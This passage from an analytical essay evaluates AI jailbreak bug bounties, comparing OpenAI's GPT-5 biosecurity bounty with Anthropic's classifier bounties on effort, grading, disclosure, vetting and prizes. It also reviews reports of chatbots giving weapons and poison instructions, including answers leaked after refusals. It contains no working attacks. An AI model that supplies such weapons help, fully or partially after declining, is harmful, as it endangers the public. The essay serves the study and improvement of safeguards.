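which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. Finding none in 1,736 hours is therefore good evidence against any rate above roughly one per 580 hours. With 4,720 hours, the limit is about one per 1,600. If ten people had spent ten hours each on GPT-5 without success, the limit would be only one per 33 hours, which leaves open the possibility that an attacker could succeed within a working week.

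The model counts all hours equally, but the experts who broke Anthropic's earlier version show that some hours are more productive than others. The UK AI Security Institute, which had deeper access, also found universal attacks on OpenAI's safeguards. A few hours from such a team may reveal more than hundreds from typical entrants.

The same entries can produce different results under different grading standards, as Anthropic's first bounty showed. A grader that counts every refusal as a safe answer can also miss partial help. SecureBio (2026) found that GPT-5.5 sometimes supplied part of the solution after declining a task.

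The table compares what the two companies have made public.

| | Sharma and colleagues | HackerOne, public challenge | Cunningham and colleagues, final version | OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 | Number not given | Entry criteria only |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours | More than 300,000 chats | About 1,736 hours | Not published |
| Standard for an answer | Half the detail of an unguarded model | Not given | Half the detail of an unguarded model | "Successfully answer", not defined |
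| Universal jailbreak found? | No | Yes, one | No | Not published |

OpenAI has therefore published none of the four things in full. The entry criteria suggest the entrants were experienced, but don't show how many made a serious attempt. In Anthropic's first bounty, fewer than half of the people invited became active.

### Would more openness help attackers?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody outside OpenAI can see which safety reports the company accepts or why. Low payouts might mean that the products are safe, that few people are looking, or that OpenAI defines success narrowly to save money. The post is about OpenAI's public safety bounty, but this criticism applies at least as well to the GPT-5 contest, because an NDA covered everything the entrants found.

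OpenAI has good reason to withhold a winning prompt, because attackers could use a published jailbreak until the company fixed it, and perhaps afterwards if a variation still worked. It probably has good reason to withhold the challenge questions too, since they could reveal which steps OpenAI considers critical to making a weapon. But these risks don't explain why OpenAI has withheld the number of entrants, the hours they spent or the grading standard. Anthropic published the hours and the standard for its own bounties without releasing a working jailbreak.

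Anthropic has shown some of its questions. Willison (2025), who writes a widely read software blog, reproduced the first one from the public challenge. For its first bounty, Anthropic chose questions that did not contain hazardous information. OpenAI could do the same, though the test would be somewhat less realistic. Sharma and colleagues recommend asking what a malicious actor would need to know, and those questions are likely to be the riskiest to publish.

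It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should disclose if anyone won. Announcing that a universal jailbreak exists, even without details, might encourage others to look for it. That is a reason to wait for a fix before announcing it, but the reason weakens as time passes and OpenAI replaces the model.

### Does vetting keep out the right people?

The forum post also lists entry by application and the NDA among the limits of OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 bounty. The GPT-5 application may also have favoured people with affiliations and a record of similar work, though this is an inference from the rules and not a published criticism. Some skilled jailbreakers work anonymously and may have neither. Others may refuse to sign an NDA, especially if their reputation depends on publishing their findings.

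It is reasonable for OpenAI to want to know who a successful entrant is, because that person would have ten answers about biology and chemistry that the company considers dangerous. Anthropic gave a more practical reason for restricting entry to a later bounty. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that the company made the programme invite-only so that it could give entrants timely feedback.

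Vetting limits what a contest without a winner can show. If the best attackers never applied, the result is weak evidence of whether they would have succeeded. Vetting need not exclude newcomers, though, since Anthropic's first group included some.

### Were the prizes large enough?

Another inference from the rules is that a prize for the first finder alone may put off people who expect strong competition. If *n* equally skilled people enter and there is a probability *W* that one of them wins the $25,000, each can expect

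25,000 × *W* / *n* dollars.

If 50 people enter and there is a 30% chance that one of them wins, the expected winnings are $150 per entrant before any discretionary award, or less than $4 an hour for someone who works for a week.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own bounty. They paid as much for an answer with half the detail as for a complete one, so entrants with better incentives might have found stronger attacks. Anthropic later tried to fix this by offering a bonus for more detailed answers.

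A modest budget can still buy a lot of work. Anthropic's first bounty cost about $20 per estimated hour, and its top reward was lower than OpenAI's. Anthropic may have received so much work because it paid for partial success on a known scale, which gave entrants who were unlikely to find a universal jailbreak a reason to continue. OpenAI later decided to double its main reward, but that would not address the lack of a similar incentive in its own bounty.

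Separately, Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for such results, and OpenAI could too. The better defence of the goal is Clymer and colleagues' argument about reusable jailbreaks, but that argument is weak where one answer is enough.

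### Can ten questions stand for everything else?

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, described a limitation of AI companies' safeguards in MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*: "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." He was not discussing the bounty, but a fixed set of questions has the same limitation, because it can test only for dangers that somebody thought to include.

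The choice of questions also strongly affects the result. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. If OpenAI's questions varied as much in difficulty, whether anyone won the main prize could have depended on the hardest question.

A fixed set of ten questions lets OpenAI compare entries fairly and prevents entrants from choosing easy targets. If the questions are varied, a prompt that gets the model to answer all ten will probably work on many others too. But a prompt that fails on one of the ten might still work on the questions that a particular attacker wants answered.

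### What other evidence adds

A bounty tests how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but most other outside evidence about OpenAI's biological safeguards measures something else. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, for example, did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters for the week-long test, so the assessment covered the model and its training but not the complete system. Three specialists spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions. The model usually refused to give detailed practical help, but rephrasing a request could weaken its refusals. It also outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's test of practical virology. An assessment like this helps to show how useful a successful jailbreak could be.

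Journalists have collected examples of harmful answers, which show that some get through but not how often. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) describes tests in which NBC News got several OpenAI models to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons. Some of those models may not have had the protection that the bounty tested. In April 2026, The New York Times reported on more than a dozen worrying chatbot conversations that experts had shared with it. One of those experts, David Relman, had tested a product for an AI company and thought the protections it added afterwards were insufficient, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint that does not identify the company. OpenAI said that one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", according to Ynetnews'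 *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

In the most relevant report, published on July 25, 2026, The Wall Street Journal wrote that hundreds of ordinary users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onwards. Some users received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Outside experts judged some of the answers accurate enough to kill.

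OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it sees a credible danger, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, adds that not everyone who asked received such detailed answers and that the number who did is not public. It is also unclear whether the users intended harm or were testing the system.

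These accounts do not show that anyone had a universal jailbreak, or which answers came from GPT-5 with its monitors running. They do show a risk, though, and OpenAI's bounty was poorly designed to measure it. OpenAI said that most of the requests concerned poisons, and a poisoner may need only one good answer. A ban can interrupt a project that requires months of questions, but it comes too late for someone who already has the instructions.
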